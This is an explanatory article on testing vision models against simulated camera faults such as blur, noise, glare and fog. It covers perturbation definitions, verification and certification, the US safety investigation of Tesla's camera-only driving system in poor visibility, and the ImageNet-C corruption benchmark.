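# Simulated camera and sensor faults as tests for vision models, and their place in certification

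## Camera faults, image changes and what it means to certify against them

A vision model is a neural network that takes the grid of numbers from a camera and returns a judgement about the scene, such as whether it contains a pedestrian, a stop sign or a runway. Cars already rely on such models, and aircraft makers want to. The numbers depend on the camera as well as the scene. A camera fault is any degradation of the image caused by the camera or its mounting, such as blur, noise, wrong exposure, dirt or misalignment. Engineers cannot easily collect enough photographs of real faults, so they simulate them by applying a formula for blur or noise to clean images, then check whether the model still answers correctly. The value of such a test to a regulator depends on where the fault enters the camera, which image changes the test covers, and whether the result rests on samples or on a proof.

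### From the scene to the model

Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, divide a vehicle camera into five parts: the lens, the camera body, the Bayer filter (a mosaic of red, green and blue filters over the sensor), the image sensor, and the image signal processor (ISP), which turns raw readings into a finished picture. They list how each part can fail and what each failure does to the image.

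Misalignment occurs before all five, at the bracket that holds the camera. A camera that has turned in its mount still takes sharp pictures, but it points in the wrong direction. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) describes such a displacement with six numbers, three for position and three for rotation. By its formula, if the focal length is 1,000 pixels, a sideways turn of one degree moves the centre of the picture by about 17 pixels.

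Most of the faults a driver would recognise occur at the lens. Dirt, scratches and condensation can appear on the glass or inside it, and poor focus blurs the image. Glare, which photographers call flare, arises when the sun or another strong light reflects inside the lens and leaves bright spots that can hide parts of the scene. A stuck shutter or diaphragm lets in too much or too little light. Even a lens in good condition has imperfections, and Jakab, Barthel and colleagues (2025), in *SOLAS*, point out that driving simulators lack realistic versions of them. When they passed two simulated fisheye images through a computer model of a two-element lens, sharpness varied between the centre of the picture and its edge, a variation that is missing from tests that blur every pixel equally.

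*VisionSIM* (2026), a simulator for robot cameras, models a pixel's brightness as the light arriving from the scene over the exposure time, transformed by the optics and by a response function that includes the ISP's processing, plus noise. *Optimizing Camera Exposure Time for Automotive Applications* (Lin, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes several sources of this noise. Photons arrive irregularly, so a pixel's count fluctuates even under constant light. The ratio of signal to this "shot noise" is the square root of the number of photons, so it is 10 for a pixel that catches 100 photons and 100 for one that catches 10,000. Heat adds false counts, which in typical cameras double with every 8 °C increase. Manufacturing flaws add a fixed pattern, and rounding to digital values adds a little more noise.

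Exposure time affects both noise and motion blur. A longer exposure collects more light, so the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the exposure time, but the blur on a moving object grows in direct proportion to it. If a road sign crosses the image at 600 pixels per second, a 10-millisecond exposure smears it over 6 pixels. Doubling the exposure improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of only 1.4 and lengthens the smear to 12 pixels. If the exposure is far too long, the brightest pixels saturate and their detail cannot be recovered. A night-time camera therefore has no setting free of both noise and blur, and a test that applies only one of them misses the trade-off that the exposure control makes between the two.

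Individual pixels can also fail. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues, 2025) catalogues the faults that threaten a spacecraft built to move about on a comet or asteroid. Radiation there produces "hot" pixels, whose output rises with exposure time even in darkness. The ISP can then spread the defect to neighbouring pixels, because each sensor cell records only one colour and a step called demosaicing fills in the other two from the cells around it.

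After demosaicing, the ISP removes noise, sharpens edges, corrects lens distortion and compresses the result. It can degrade the model's input even when no part is broken. *Impact of ISP Tuning on Object Detection* recorded a gradual loss of performance as the ISP settings moved away from their defaults, and most of the additional errors were missed objects, the worst kind for a car. Ceccarelli and Secci, like most builders of test sets, change finished pictures. This is a weakness when simulating sensor noise, because real noise arises before demosaicing and noise removal, which alter it, while noise added to a finished picture skips both steps.

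### Device or scene

Fog scatters light before it reaches the camera, so it changes the image even when the camera is working correctly. Condensation on the lens may produce a very similar image, but it is a camera fault. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses a hazard checklist, CV-HAZOP, that separates such causes by whether they arise in the light source, the medium, the object, the observer (meaning the camera) or the algorithm. Fog falls under the medium, while defocus falls under the observer.

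Test collections seldom separate camera faults from changes in the scene. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Panoptic Segmentation for Automated Driving*, applied 19 kinds of degradation to street photographs, including night, snow, fog, mud on the lens, compression and sensor noise. The models they tested had to assign every pixel to an object or a surface. Two device faults, droplets on the lens and Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, harmed performance most, and an average over all 19 would have hidden this. Ceccarelli and Secci list rain and ice among camera failures, which is defensible for drops and frost on the lens but not for rain falling ten metres ahead. Some simulated changes have no definite cause. For example, a uniformly darker picture can represent dusk or too short an exposure.

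The cause of an image change matters because of the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to work, such as weather, light and speed. A manufacturer can rule out fog by declaring that the system must not operate in it, but cannot rule out a dirty lens this way, because a lens can be dirty even when the weather, light and speed are all within the domain. A draft standard on statistical tests of neural networks from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) makes the same distinction for a speech recogniser designed for German as spoken in Germany. It treats noise from a poor microphone as an unusual condition inside the domain and Austrian German as outside it.

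Faults can also occur together. *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection* classified 30 sources of degradation and simulated two of them, an obstruction and windscreen distortion, both separately and together. The drop in detection performance with both faults differed from the sum of the drops with each alone. A model that passes tests of individual faults may therefore still fail when two occur together, which is why the ISO/IEC draft requires tests of meaningful combinations.

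The test has to include the model, although measuring the camera alone would be simpler. The automotive image quality standard from IEEE (2025) provides test methods for factors including flare, noise and dynamic range. But Lin and colleagues found that the traditional measures of sharpness and noise correlate poorly with how well computer vision performs. Wang and colleagues found two measures that closely track their models' performance, but both compare the degraded picture with its clean original, which is available in a laboratory but not in a car on the road.

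### Two ways to describe a change

A test needs an exact statement of which altered images count. The usual mathematics treats a grey image with n pixels as a list of n numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white), or equivalently as one point in a space of n dimensions. A norm measures how far an altered image x′ lies from the original x. Two norms dominate the literature that Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, survey:

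- L-infinity, the largest change in any one pixel: ‖x′ − x‖∞ = max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|
- L2, the ordinary straight-line distance: ‖x′ − x‖₂ = √(Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²)

A norm-bounded perturbation is any change to the pixels whose size, measured in a chosen norm, stays below a fixed number ε. The images these changes can produce form a "ball" around the original, and each pixel may change independently of the others.

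A semantic perturbation alters an image through a few parameters with a physical meaning, such as blur length or brightness shift, which set the severity of the simulated fault. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, define it by a function g that takes the original image and the parameters and returns the altered image. The set under test is then every image g can produce with the parameters in their permitted ranges. Norm-bounded perturbations are a special case of this definition, with one free parameter for every pixel.

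A change in brightness shows how different the two sets are. Suppose we add 0.1 to every pixel of a 32 by 32 greyscale image, and no pixel passes the maximum of 1. The change has an L-infinity size of 0.1, the largest change to any pixel, and an L2 size of 3.2, the square root of 1,024 × 0.01. As the shift goes from 0 to 0.1, the resulting images form a line segment in a space of 1,024 dimensions. The smallest L-infinity ball centred on the original image that contains this segment also contains all 2^1024 patterns in which each pixel either rises or falls by 0.1. The corresponding L2 ball has a radius of 3.2, so it can contain an image in which ten pixels change from black to white and the rest stay the same, a change with an L2 size of √10, or about 3.16.

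Blur makes the mismatch worse. Suppose a row of six pixels across a sharp edge has the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. A mild blur that replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours, repeating the end values at the borders, turns the row into 0, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1. Four pixels keep their values, and the two at the edge each change by one third. An L-infinity ball needs a radius of at least one third to contain this blur, and a ball that large allows every pixel in the picture to change by a third. It therefore also contains changes that no three-pixel blur produces, such as the row 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, which has lost two thirds of its contrast, and flat surfaces covered in heavy speckle.

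A proof for the whole ball would cover the blur inside it, so the method is valid, but such a proof is very hard to obtain. If the proof attempt fails, the cause may be one of the speckled images, so the engineer can't tell from the failure whether the model handles blur. For changes such as hue, lightness and rotation, Mohapatra and colleagues could guarantee ranges two to three orders of magnitude larger by working with the parameters directly than by converting the changes into pixel norms. Durand and colleagues raise the same objection for camera movement, since a ball big enough to contain the shifted views drops the constraints that define them.

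Norm balls still have one advantage, which is that nobody has to foresee the fault. A small ball covers every degradation that stays within its radius, including those no engineer has listed, whereas a proof about brightness does not cover a brightness change combined with a smear of mud. But the radius must usually be so small that blur across a sharp edge falls outside it. For faults that a camera is known to develop, the semantic description is the better tool, provided that g resembles the real fault. That has to be checked empirically, because a proof about g cannot establish it.

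### Local robustness and the answer that must survive

A model is locally robust on an image x, for a stated set S(x) of perturbed versions, if its output is correct for every x′ in S(x). For a classifier, Li and colleagues restate this as a search for the worst case, which is the smallest difference between the true class's score and any wrong class's score across all images in S(x). If that difference is above zero, the model classifies every image in the set correctly. A single image in S(x) on which the model fails is a counterexample that refutes the property.

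A "local" proof applies only to one photograph, so a proof for one picture of a runway does not carry over to a picture taken a second later.

"Correct" also needs careful definition, because some work checks only that the output stays unchanged. Mohapatra and colleagues, for instance, compare the output with the class the model predicted for the clean image, so a model that mistakes a lorry for a bridge at every brightness passes. Hu and colleagues distinguish the two requirements as correctness-preservation and prediction-preservation. Prediction-preservation can be checked without human labels, but it does not show whether the original prediction was right.

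Both versions require that the image still contain enough information to determine the correct answer after the fault is applied, which a formula does not guarantee. A slightly darkened photograph of a pedestrian still shows a pedestrian, but once every pixel is 0, it could have been a photograph of anything. A model required to answer "pedestrian" for that black frame would have to report pedestrians in every black frame, including those from empty roads. Strong blur makes small or distant objects unrecognizable while large ones remain recognizable, so a single limit on severity may be too strict for one object in a picture and too lax for another.

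To find the limit experimentally, Hu and colleagues showed about 2,000 people clean and degraded images for a fifth of a second each and asked whether each image showed a car. For each of eight kinds of degradation, they located the point where human accuracy dropped significantly, on a scale of visible change from 0 (none) towards 1. People coped with defocus up to 0.98 but with random colour shifts only up to 0.48. The resulting rule is that the model's accuracy must not fall either when the degradation is below the human limit.

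They then checked ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, against the limit for Gaussian noise and concluded that it did not meet the requirement. The result supports only a weaker conclusion, that the test failed to show the model met the requirement. The estimated loss of accuracy was 0.45 percentage points with a standard error of 0.61, which is too uncertain to show that the model fell short. The limits also hold only for the task and the kind of image that produced them. The limit for simulated frost dropped from 0.84 to 0.61 on another dataset with much smaller images. Similarly, a blur limit based on recognising a car at a glance cannot be assumed to hold for judging the car's distance.

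Some faults change the correct answer as well as the image. If a camera has turned by a degree, the runway appears in a different place, and a model that reports the runway's position should report the new one. The ISO/IEC draft therefore suggests specifying in advance whether the output should stay fixed or shift within a given limit.

Beyond the limit, the system should instead be required to notice the fault and stop relying on the camera. Gallon and colleagues describe how the Mars helicopter Ingenuity was designed to steer by its motion sensors alone during take-off and landing, when rising dust would have made its camera useless.

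### Samples, statistical guarantees and proofs

Evidence that a model withstands a camera fault comes in three grades. The lowest is the sampled test, in which a tester runs the model on chosen images at chosen severities and counts the errors. This works on any model of any size, and on faults that nobody can describe with a simple formula. The test can also be closed-loop, meaning that the model's output steers a real or simulated vehicle and so determines what the camera records next. A proof about a single image leaves out that feedback. Any failure a sampled test finds is conclusive, but a pass doesn't rule out failures at untested severities, because severity varies continuously. Mohapatra and colleagues give the example of a tester who tries a million rotation angles between 0 and 90 degrees. The model may pass at 30 degrees and at 30.00009 degrees and still fail at some angle in between.

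A statistical guarantee quantifies that gap. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 blur lengths at random for one image and the model passes them all. The tester can then be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than one in a thousand blur lengths drawn in the same way for that image. The ISO/IEC draft describes more efficient statistical methods, which compare an estimated probability of failure with a critical level set beforehand. These methods allow rare counterexamples by design, and their results mean little if real blur is distributed differently from the tester's samples. A failure rate of one in a thousand is also not obviously small, since at 30 frames a second it would produce a wrong frame about every 33 seconds if frames were independent draws.

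Li and colleagues describe a stronger kind of statistical guarantee, which they call probabilistic verification. It covers every perturbation in the set, but the procedure may wrongly approve a non-robust image with some small probability, such as 0.1%. It requires no assumption about how often each severity occurs. However, the guarantee applies to a "smoothed" version of the model that pools its answers over many randomly altered copies of the input, which multiplies the computing time for each frame.

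A proof is the highest grade. A verifier is a program that searches for a proof of local robustness or for an image that breaks it. To test a semantic perturbation, it needs a mathematical description of the fault. Blur, for example, can be described as a set of averaging weights that vary with one parameter. The companion standard on formal methods by ISO/IEC (2023) lists three possible outcomes, which are a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Inconclusive results are common because complete verifiers, which always settle the question if they have enough time, must solve an NP-complete problem. This means that no known method solves all cases in a time that grows moderately with the size of the network. Incomplete verifiers are faster because they calculate with a simplified, larger set of possible outputs, but they sometimes fail to prove a true property. In the survey by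 Li and colleagues, complete methods scaled to networks for images of 32 by 32 pixels, while probabilistic methods handled ImageNet, a standard collection of ordinary photographs.

A higher grade is therefore not always more informative. A manufacturer may learn less from a proof for a small network and a crude model of blur than from a large sampled test of the actual product on footage containing real camera shake.

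### A certificate is not a certification

A successful verification produces a robustness certificate, which is a proof, or a statistical guarantee with a stated confidence, that a model is locally robust on one image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. If a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and a verifier proves robustness for 60 of those 90, certified accuracy is 60%. The model may not be robust on the other 30, or the verifier may have been too coarse to decide.

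Certification usually means that an outside party confirms in writing that a product, process or service meets a stated set of requirements. This is the definition Tambon, Laberge and colleagues adopt in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), and it is easily confused with the similar term above. For cars and aircraft, the party that decides is a regulator, and it certifies the whole product. Tambon and colleagues reviewed 217 research papers on the topic and found that robustness was one of six main themes. Researchers mostly studied it separately from the others, which include uncertainty and explainability. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), from a French working group with members from aeronautics, automotive and rail, lists robustness as one of seven challenges. Three years later, *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification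 in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) still described a significant gap between academic results and what certification requires.

Part of the gap arises because a certificate holds only for the chosen faults, severity range and test images, and an applicant for certification has to justify those choices. The applicant must show that the simulated blur resembles what this camera produces on this mount, that the severity range includes the worst blur vibration will cause in service, and that the photographs represent the operational design domain. Aviation regulators have begun to specify what this justification must contain, and a verifier can supply only some of it.

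## Tesla's driving system in glare, fog and dust: the US safety investigation

In the United States, manufacturers declare that their cars meet federal standards and can sell them without government approval of the model. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates suspected defects afterwards and can order a recall. It therefore tends to ask about testing after crashes, as it did with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates using cameras alone while a human driver supervises.

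### From four crashes to nine

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, covering an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area where visibility was reduced by conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one crash the car killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury.

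On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, this is the last step before the agency either closes a case or presses for a recall, and it typically takes up to 18 months. The opening summary, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one death and one injury, and covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, now including models up to 2026. Its table also lists two "injury incidents", perhaps because the fatal crash is one of them, so adding up the rows could overcount the casualties. NHTSA learned of seven of the nine crashes from the media or from reports that companies must file under a standing NHTSA order, and of the other two from Tesla. The agency is examining six more recent incidents that are not in the count.

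The count of nine crashes is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. The count also can't be converted into a crash rate for fog or glare. NHTSA has since asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility. The crashes show that the failure happens on real roads, but its frequency is unknown.

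### A monitor for the cameras

Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports that engineers warned the chief executive, Elon Musk, that rain or sun could blind the cameras, and that Musk later defended the decision by saying that radar added more noise than signal. As part of the change, Tesla built a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras no longer see well enough and warn the driver.

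Engineers call such a component a runtime monitor. It runs alongside the perception model (the network that finds vehicles, people and lanes in the image) and checks whether the system can still rely on the model's output. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, explain that the model's own confidence scores are not enough because a neural network can be highly confident and wrong. They add that a monitor should be simple, so that engineers can make it very reliable, and that it must trigger a response as well as detect the problem.

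In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's monitor either did not detect the condition that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in which the monitor failed in this way. In each of those, FSD's perception model also failed, either losing track of a vehicle ahead or never detecting it.

A late alert is little better than no alert. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres per second. If a driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels 42 metres before braking starts, and at a firm deceleration of 7 metres per second squared it needs another 55 metres to stop. The alert therefore has to come almost 100 metres before a stationary obstacle. A test that counts only detections would give a full score to a monitor that responds to the fault one second before the collision.

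NHTSA has narrowed its description of the defect. In October 2024 it described a failure of the system's "engineering controls" to react appropriately to reduced visibility, which could include poor perception. Since March 2026 it has described a failure of the degradation detection system to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. Under the newer description, NHTSA needs to show only that the car should have detected the problem and warned the driver in time, not that a camera should see through fog.

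Tesla has changed the monitor at least once. It reported a fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it.

A second change concerns the image itself. Tesla said in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare, according to NHTSA's closing summary of the preliminary evaluation (2026), which has the same title and date as the opening summary of the engineering analysis. If the name means that the network receives raw sensor readings, the technique could preserve detail that later image processing discards. It could not restore detail in pixels that had already saturated, so Tesla's claim that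 it eliminates the degradation needs supporting test results.

### What the agency asks about testing

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July, contains 24 requests. On perception, Tesla must report the system's maximum distance for detecting an object, its maximum distance for classifying one, and how accurately it measures relative speed. Tesla must give each figure for clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and state the severity, for instance as fog density or visibility range. If it lacks these figures, it may provide comparable test data or, if it has none, must explain how and why it expects performance to differ from the ideal.

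The agency also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscuring condition once it comes into view, and how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged or hand over, to alert the driver, and to disengage after the alert. Tesla must list the conditions that the system cannot recognise.

NHTSA asks how many of the training, validation and test examples for two versions of the monitor, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, show fog, glare or airborne dust. It wants ten randomly selected training examples of each condition that triggers the failsafe, the triggering threshold, and counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. It also asks about every update since April 2023 that reduced false detections and the needless braking they cause, including any effect on missed detections.

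That last request concerns a difficulty in building monitors. A monitor that checks the image once a second and raises a false alarm in only 0.1% of checks would still interrupt the driver 3.6 times an hour. A higher alarm threshold reduces the interruptions but lets more bad images through. The alert's design involves a similar compromise, because the driver may miss the warning even when the monitor detects the condition correctly. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and the agency wants the studies behind that decision.

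The letter also demands all validation work in reduced visibility from before and after Tesla switched to cameras alone, and everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The document's contents are not public, so Electrek is guessing from the title when it says the document almost certainly shows radar detecting what cameras miss.

NHTSA's detailed letter sets no pass mark. The agency does not specify how far the system must see in fog of a given density, how early an alert must come, or whether simulated images are acceptable as evidence. It is collecting whatever tests Tesla chose to run, which puts it in a much weaker position than a regulator that agrees the tests with the manufacturer in advance.

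### Tesla's reply and the state of the case

Tesla's public position is that FSD cannot drive the car by itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times, as an Associated Press story in Daily Journal's *US to probe Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ system after pedestrian killed* reported when the case opened. This position assigns responsibility to the driver, but drivers can take over in time only if they can tell that they need to. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) had raised the possibility that drivers did not know they were responsible for selecting the operational design domain. Excluding fog from that domain helps only if the driver or the car notices the fog. Yet Tesla's publicity has also presented FSD as able to drive in poor visibility. The agency has asked the company to justify statements including "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions"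 and Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

Most of Tesla's technical defence is confidential. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla argued that publishing the answers it had marked confidential would help competitors improve their vehicles and let "nefarious actors" smear its brand. One of its 2025 replies has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). The public knows about Tesla's tests and analysis largely through the agency's summaries, and outside researchers cannot check either side's account.

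The answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on tests, design changes, driver alerts and "Radar Saves Us". The answers on detection distances, timing and the monitor's training data were still due in August. In early December 2026 the engineering analysis was still open, and NHTSA had announced no recall. If the analysis takes the typical 18 months, it will run until about September 2027.

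### What an altered image can reproduce

NHTSA groups glare, fog and dust together because the vehicle "cannot clear" them and they stop the system from classifying objects or the path ahead. By contrast, wipers can clear ordinary rain and headlights can deal with darkness. For someone building a test, it is more useful to separate device faults from changes in the scene, because that distinction determines how much information the simulation needs.

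Glare inside the lens is the easiest of the three to add to an existing photograph. A program can brighten a region, add flare spots and cap pixel values at the maximum. But when the sun enters the frame, a real camera may shorten the exposure, which darkens the road and makes noise more visible in the shadows, so a bright patch pasted onto a well-exposed picture is too easy a test. The agency notes in a footnote that exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the sensor, so the relevant tests for this case use glare too severe for that compensation to correct. Glare from a wet road is harder still to simulate, because its position depends on the sun, the surface and the camera, and a convincing version requires changing the scene itself.

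Fog requires the distance to everything in the picture. In the standard formula, a point with clear-air brightness J at distance d appears with brightness

I = J·e^(−βd) + A·(1 − e^(−βd)),

where A is the brightness of the fog and β its density. If visibility is 100 metres, by the usual definition that contrast has fallen to 5% at that distance, β is about 0.03 per metre. A car 20 metres ahead then keeps 55% of its contrast and one at 50 metres keeps 22%. A uniform grey veil over the whole photograph would weaken both equally, and could pass a model that misses exactly the distant vehicles a driver needs to know about. With a depth measurement for every pixel, however, even fog can be written as a semantic perturbation with β as its parameter. Drifting banks of fog, or headlights scattering in it at night, go beyond the formula.

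Dust on the lens is a camera fault, and a tester can simulate it by altering the image. A cloud of dust behind a lorry has a shape, moves with the wind and may hide the lorry completely, so the tester has to model it as part of a three-dimensional scene. The two can look alike in a single frame, but over several frames dust on the lens stays in the same place in the image while the road moves past it. A monitor can use this difference to tell them apart, and testing whether it does requires a sequence of frames rather than unrelated still images.

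Testers also cannot use still images to answer the agency's questions about timing. They need a sequence in which the severity rises, and a record of when the perception model first fails and when the alert appears. Recorded video is enough if the car's reaction does not matter. Once the car slows or steers in response, the later frames no longer match what its cameras would record, so the test has to be closed-loop.

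### Two components, two tests

The same simulated fault can test both the perception model and the monitor, but the correct result is different for each. The perception model should keep detecting the vehicle ahead for as long as the image contains enough information. The monitor should raise no alarm while the model detects the vehicle reliably, but should raise one before detection fails. Once dust hides the vehicle entirely, only the monitor can be tested.

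A perception model and its monitor can each meet their own specifications and still leave a gap. For example, the model might work reliably when visibility is at least 80 metres, and the monitor might reliably raise an alarm when visibility drops below 40. A team that tests the model down to 80 metres and the monitor below 40 will pass both, even if at 60 metres the model misses vehicles and the monitor raises no alarm. Only a test that runs both components on the same images, across the whole range of severities, will find this gap.

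The scoring can also hide the gap. If the test labels are "fog" and "clear", a monitor scores well for recognising fog even when the fog caused no error. Ferreira and colleagues argue for judging monitors by whether they catch wrong predictions, because a model can handle some unusual images correctly and fail on some ordinary ones. NHTSA's request for correct alarms and misses does not specify whether Tesla should count fog or wrong predictions. If Tesla counted fog, it could report a very low miss rate for a monitor that raises no alarm in the light fog where the perception model begins to fail.

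The response to an alarm also matters. Ferreira and colleagues list a backup sensor as one remedy for a failed sensor, but in a car that perceives the road only through cameras, fog or a low sun can impair several cameras at once. The main options left are then to slow down and alert the driver. Both take time, and a robustness certificate for the perception model doesn't cover either response.

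## ImageNet-C: simulated corruptions and how well they predict real photographs

NHTSA's letter to Tesla doesn't prescribe a list of faults to test, but researchers have had one since 2019, when Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. ImageNet-C applies simulated damage to ImageNet's validation images, which are photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Many later test sets, including some for driving, reuse its formulas. Scores on ImageNet-C seem to predict which of two models handles real blur better. They are much weaker predictors of how often either model will fail, or of how it will handle photographs that differ in other ways.

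### Fifteen corruptions and one score

The benchmark calls its image changes "corruptions" and sorts them into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five severities, so every photograph appears in 75 damaged versions. Like most test collections, the list mixes camera faults, such as noise, defocus and motion blur, with changes in the scene, such as snow and fog. Brightness could belong to either group, though Hendrycks and Dietterich attribute it to daylight. Mud on the lens appears only in an extra set of four corruptions meant for tuning models, and glare is missing.

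ImageNet-C also omits displaced cameras, although a companion set, ImageNet-P, includes small tilts and rotations. ImageNet-P measures how often a classifier's prediction changes from one frame to the next, whether or not the first prediction was right. When the scale of the picture changed slightly, the classifier ResNet-18's prediction changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

For ImageNet-C the score compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. If E(s,c) is the share of images that a model misclassifies under corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

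CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [E_AlexNet(1,c) + … + E_AlexNet(5,c)].

The mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of the 15 CE values, which researchers usually express as percentages. Suppose a model misclassifies 25%, 27%, 31%, 36% and 42% of images at the five brightness levels, an average of 32.2%. AlexNet's average is 56.5%, so the model's CE is 32.2 / 56.5, or 57%. That is also the brightness CE of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18. Multiplying its CE values by AlexNet's error rates shows how often it fails:

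| Corruption | AlexNet's average error | ResNet-50's CE | ResNet-50's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57% | 32% |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 77% | 47% |
| Motion blur | 78.6% | 78% | 61% |
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80% | 71% |

Compression and motion blur have almost the same CE, but ResNet-50 is wrong on 47% of the compressed images and 61% of the blurred ones. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, which is useful for ranking classifiers. Someone deciding whether to approve a product needs the error rates in the last column.

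The average also doesn't match Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness, which is the probability of a correct answer when corruptions occur about as often as they do in the world. The mCE gives all 15 corruptions and all five severities equal weight, so pixelation counts as much as defocus regardless of the camera.

A model can also get a lower mCE simply by classifying clean images better. ResNet-50's mCE is 76.7%, but it misclassifies only 23.9% of clean images, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. The relative mCE therefore subtracts each model's clean error before comparing the two. JPEG compression raises the error of ResNet-50 by about 23 percentage points and that of AlexNet by about 17, a ratio of roughly 1.3. Averaged over all corruptions, ResNet-50's relative mCE is 105%, so it lost slightly more accuracy than AlexNet.

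Hendrycks and Dietterich tried removing noise from images before passing them to ResNet-50, but the model's mCE worsened from 76.7% to 82.1%. They suspect that this step also removed fine detail from images without noise. Tuning a camera's image signal processor to correct one fault can evidently make the model worse at handling others.

### Scores of recent models

Models have improved a great deal since then. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an ImageNet-C score of 19.6 (lower is better) for a Meta model trained on images without labels, compared with 24.1 for its predecessor DINOv2 and 30.0 for Google's SigLIP 2. If these are mCE values, the benchmark's usual unit, DINOv3 makes about a fifth as many errors as AlexNet. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images does not explain the differences, since SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate on them than DINOv3 (89.1% against 88.4%).

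This DINOv3 model has seven billion parameters, about 270 times as many as ResNet-50. It is far too large for complete verifiers, so for now evidence of its robustness has to come from samples or statistical guarantees.

However, *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that six large models from OpenAI and Meta were generally not robust to nine kinds of everyday image change, such as compression and changes in brightness. It measured how far each change moved the embedding, the list of numbers with which a model summarises an image for later use. The changes also reduced accuracy on tasks that used the embeddings.

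Scores from different studies are hard to compare, even when they share a name. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) computes an mCE over 49 corruption types for models that answer questions about pictures. Qwen3-VL-30B scores 62.9% on one set of questions. AlexNet cannot answer questions, so this percentage is relative to some other baseline and can't be compared directly with DINOv3's score.

### Does the score predict performance on new photographs?

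In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, including norm-bounded attacks and 38 corruptions. Others used unaltered photographs, such as those in ImageNetV2, a dataset collected by repeating the procedure behind the original ImageNet test set.

More accurate models tend to do better on any new photographs, so Taori and colleagues first removed that effect. They fitted a curve β to 78 models that had received no special robustness training, predicting accuracy on the new test from accuracy on the standard one. A model's effective robustness is what it achieves beyond the prediction:

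ρ = acc_new − β(acc_standard).

If ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy typically reach 68% on the new photographs, a model with the same standard accuracy that reaches 71% has an effective robustness of three percentage points.

Effective robustness to corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24, so differences in one account for about 6% of the variance in the other. For norm-bounded attacks, the correlation was practically zero (−0.05). Most special training methods gave no benefit on the natural photographs. Training on much more data sometimes helped, but at best it reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

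This is strong evidence against treating mCE as a general measure of robustness, but much weaker evidence against using simulated blur to predict performance under real blur. Nobody selected the ImageNetV2 photographs for blur or noise, so a model could handle blur perfectly and gain nothing on these mostly sharp pictures. Taori and colleagues warn that their result concerns averages over many corruptions. Some single corruptions, including brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted results on natural images better, although models trained on those two did not gain substantial effective robustness on the newly collected datasets.

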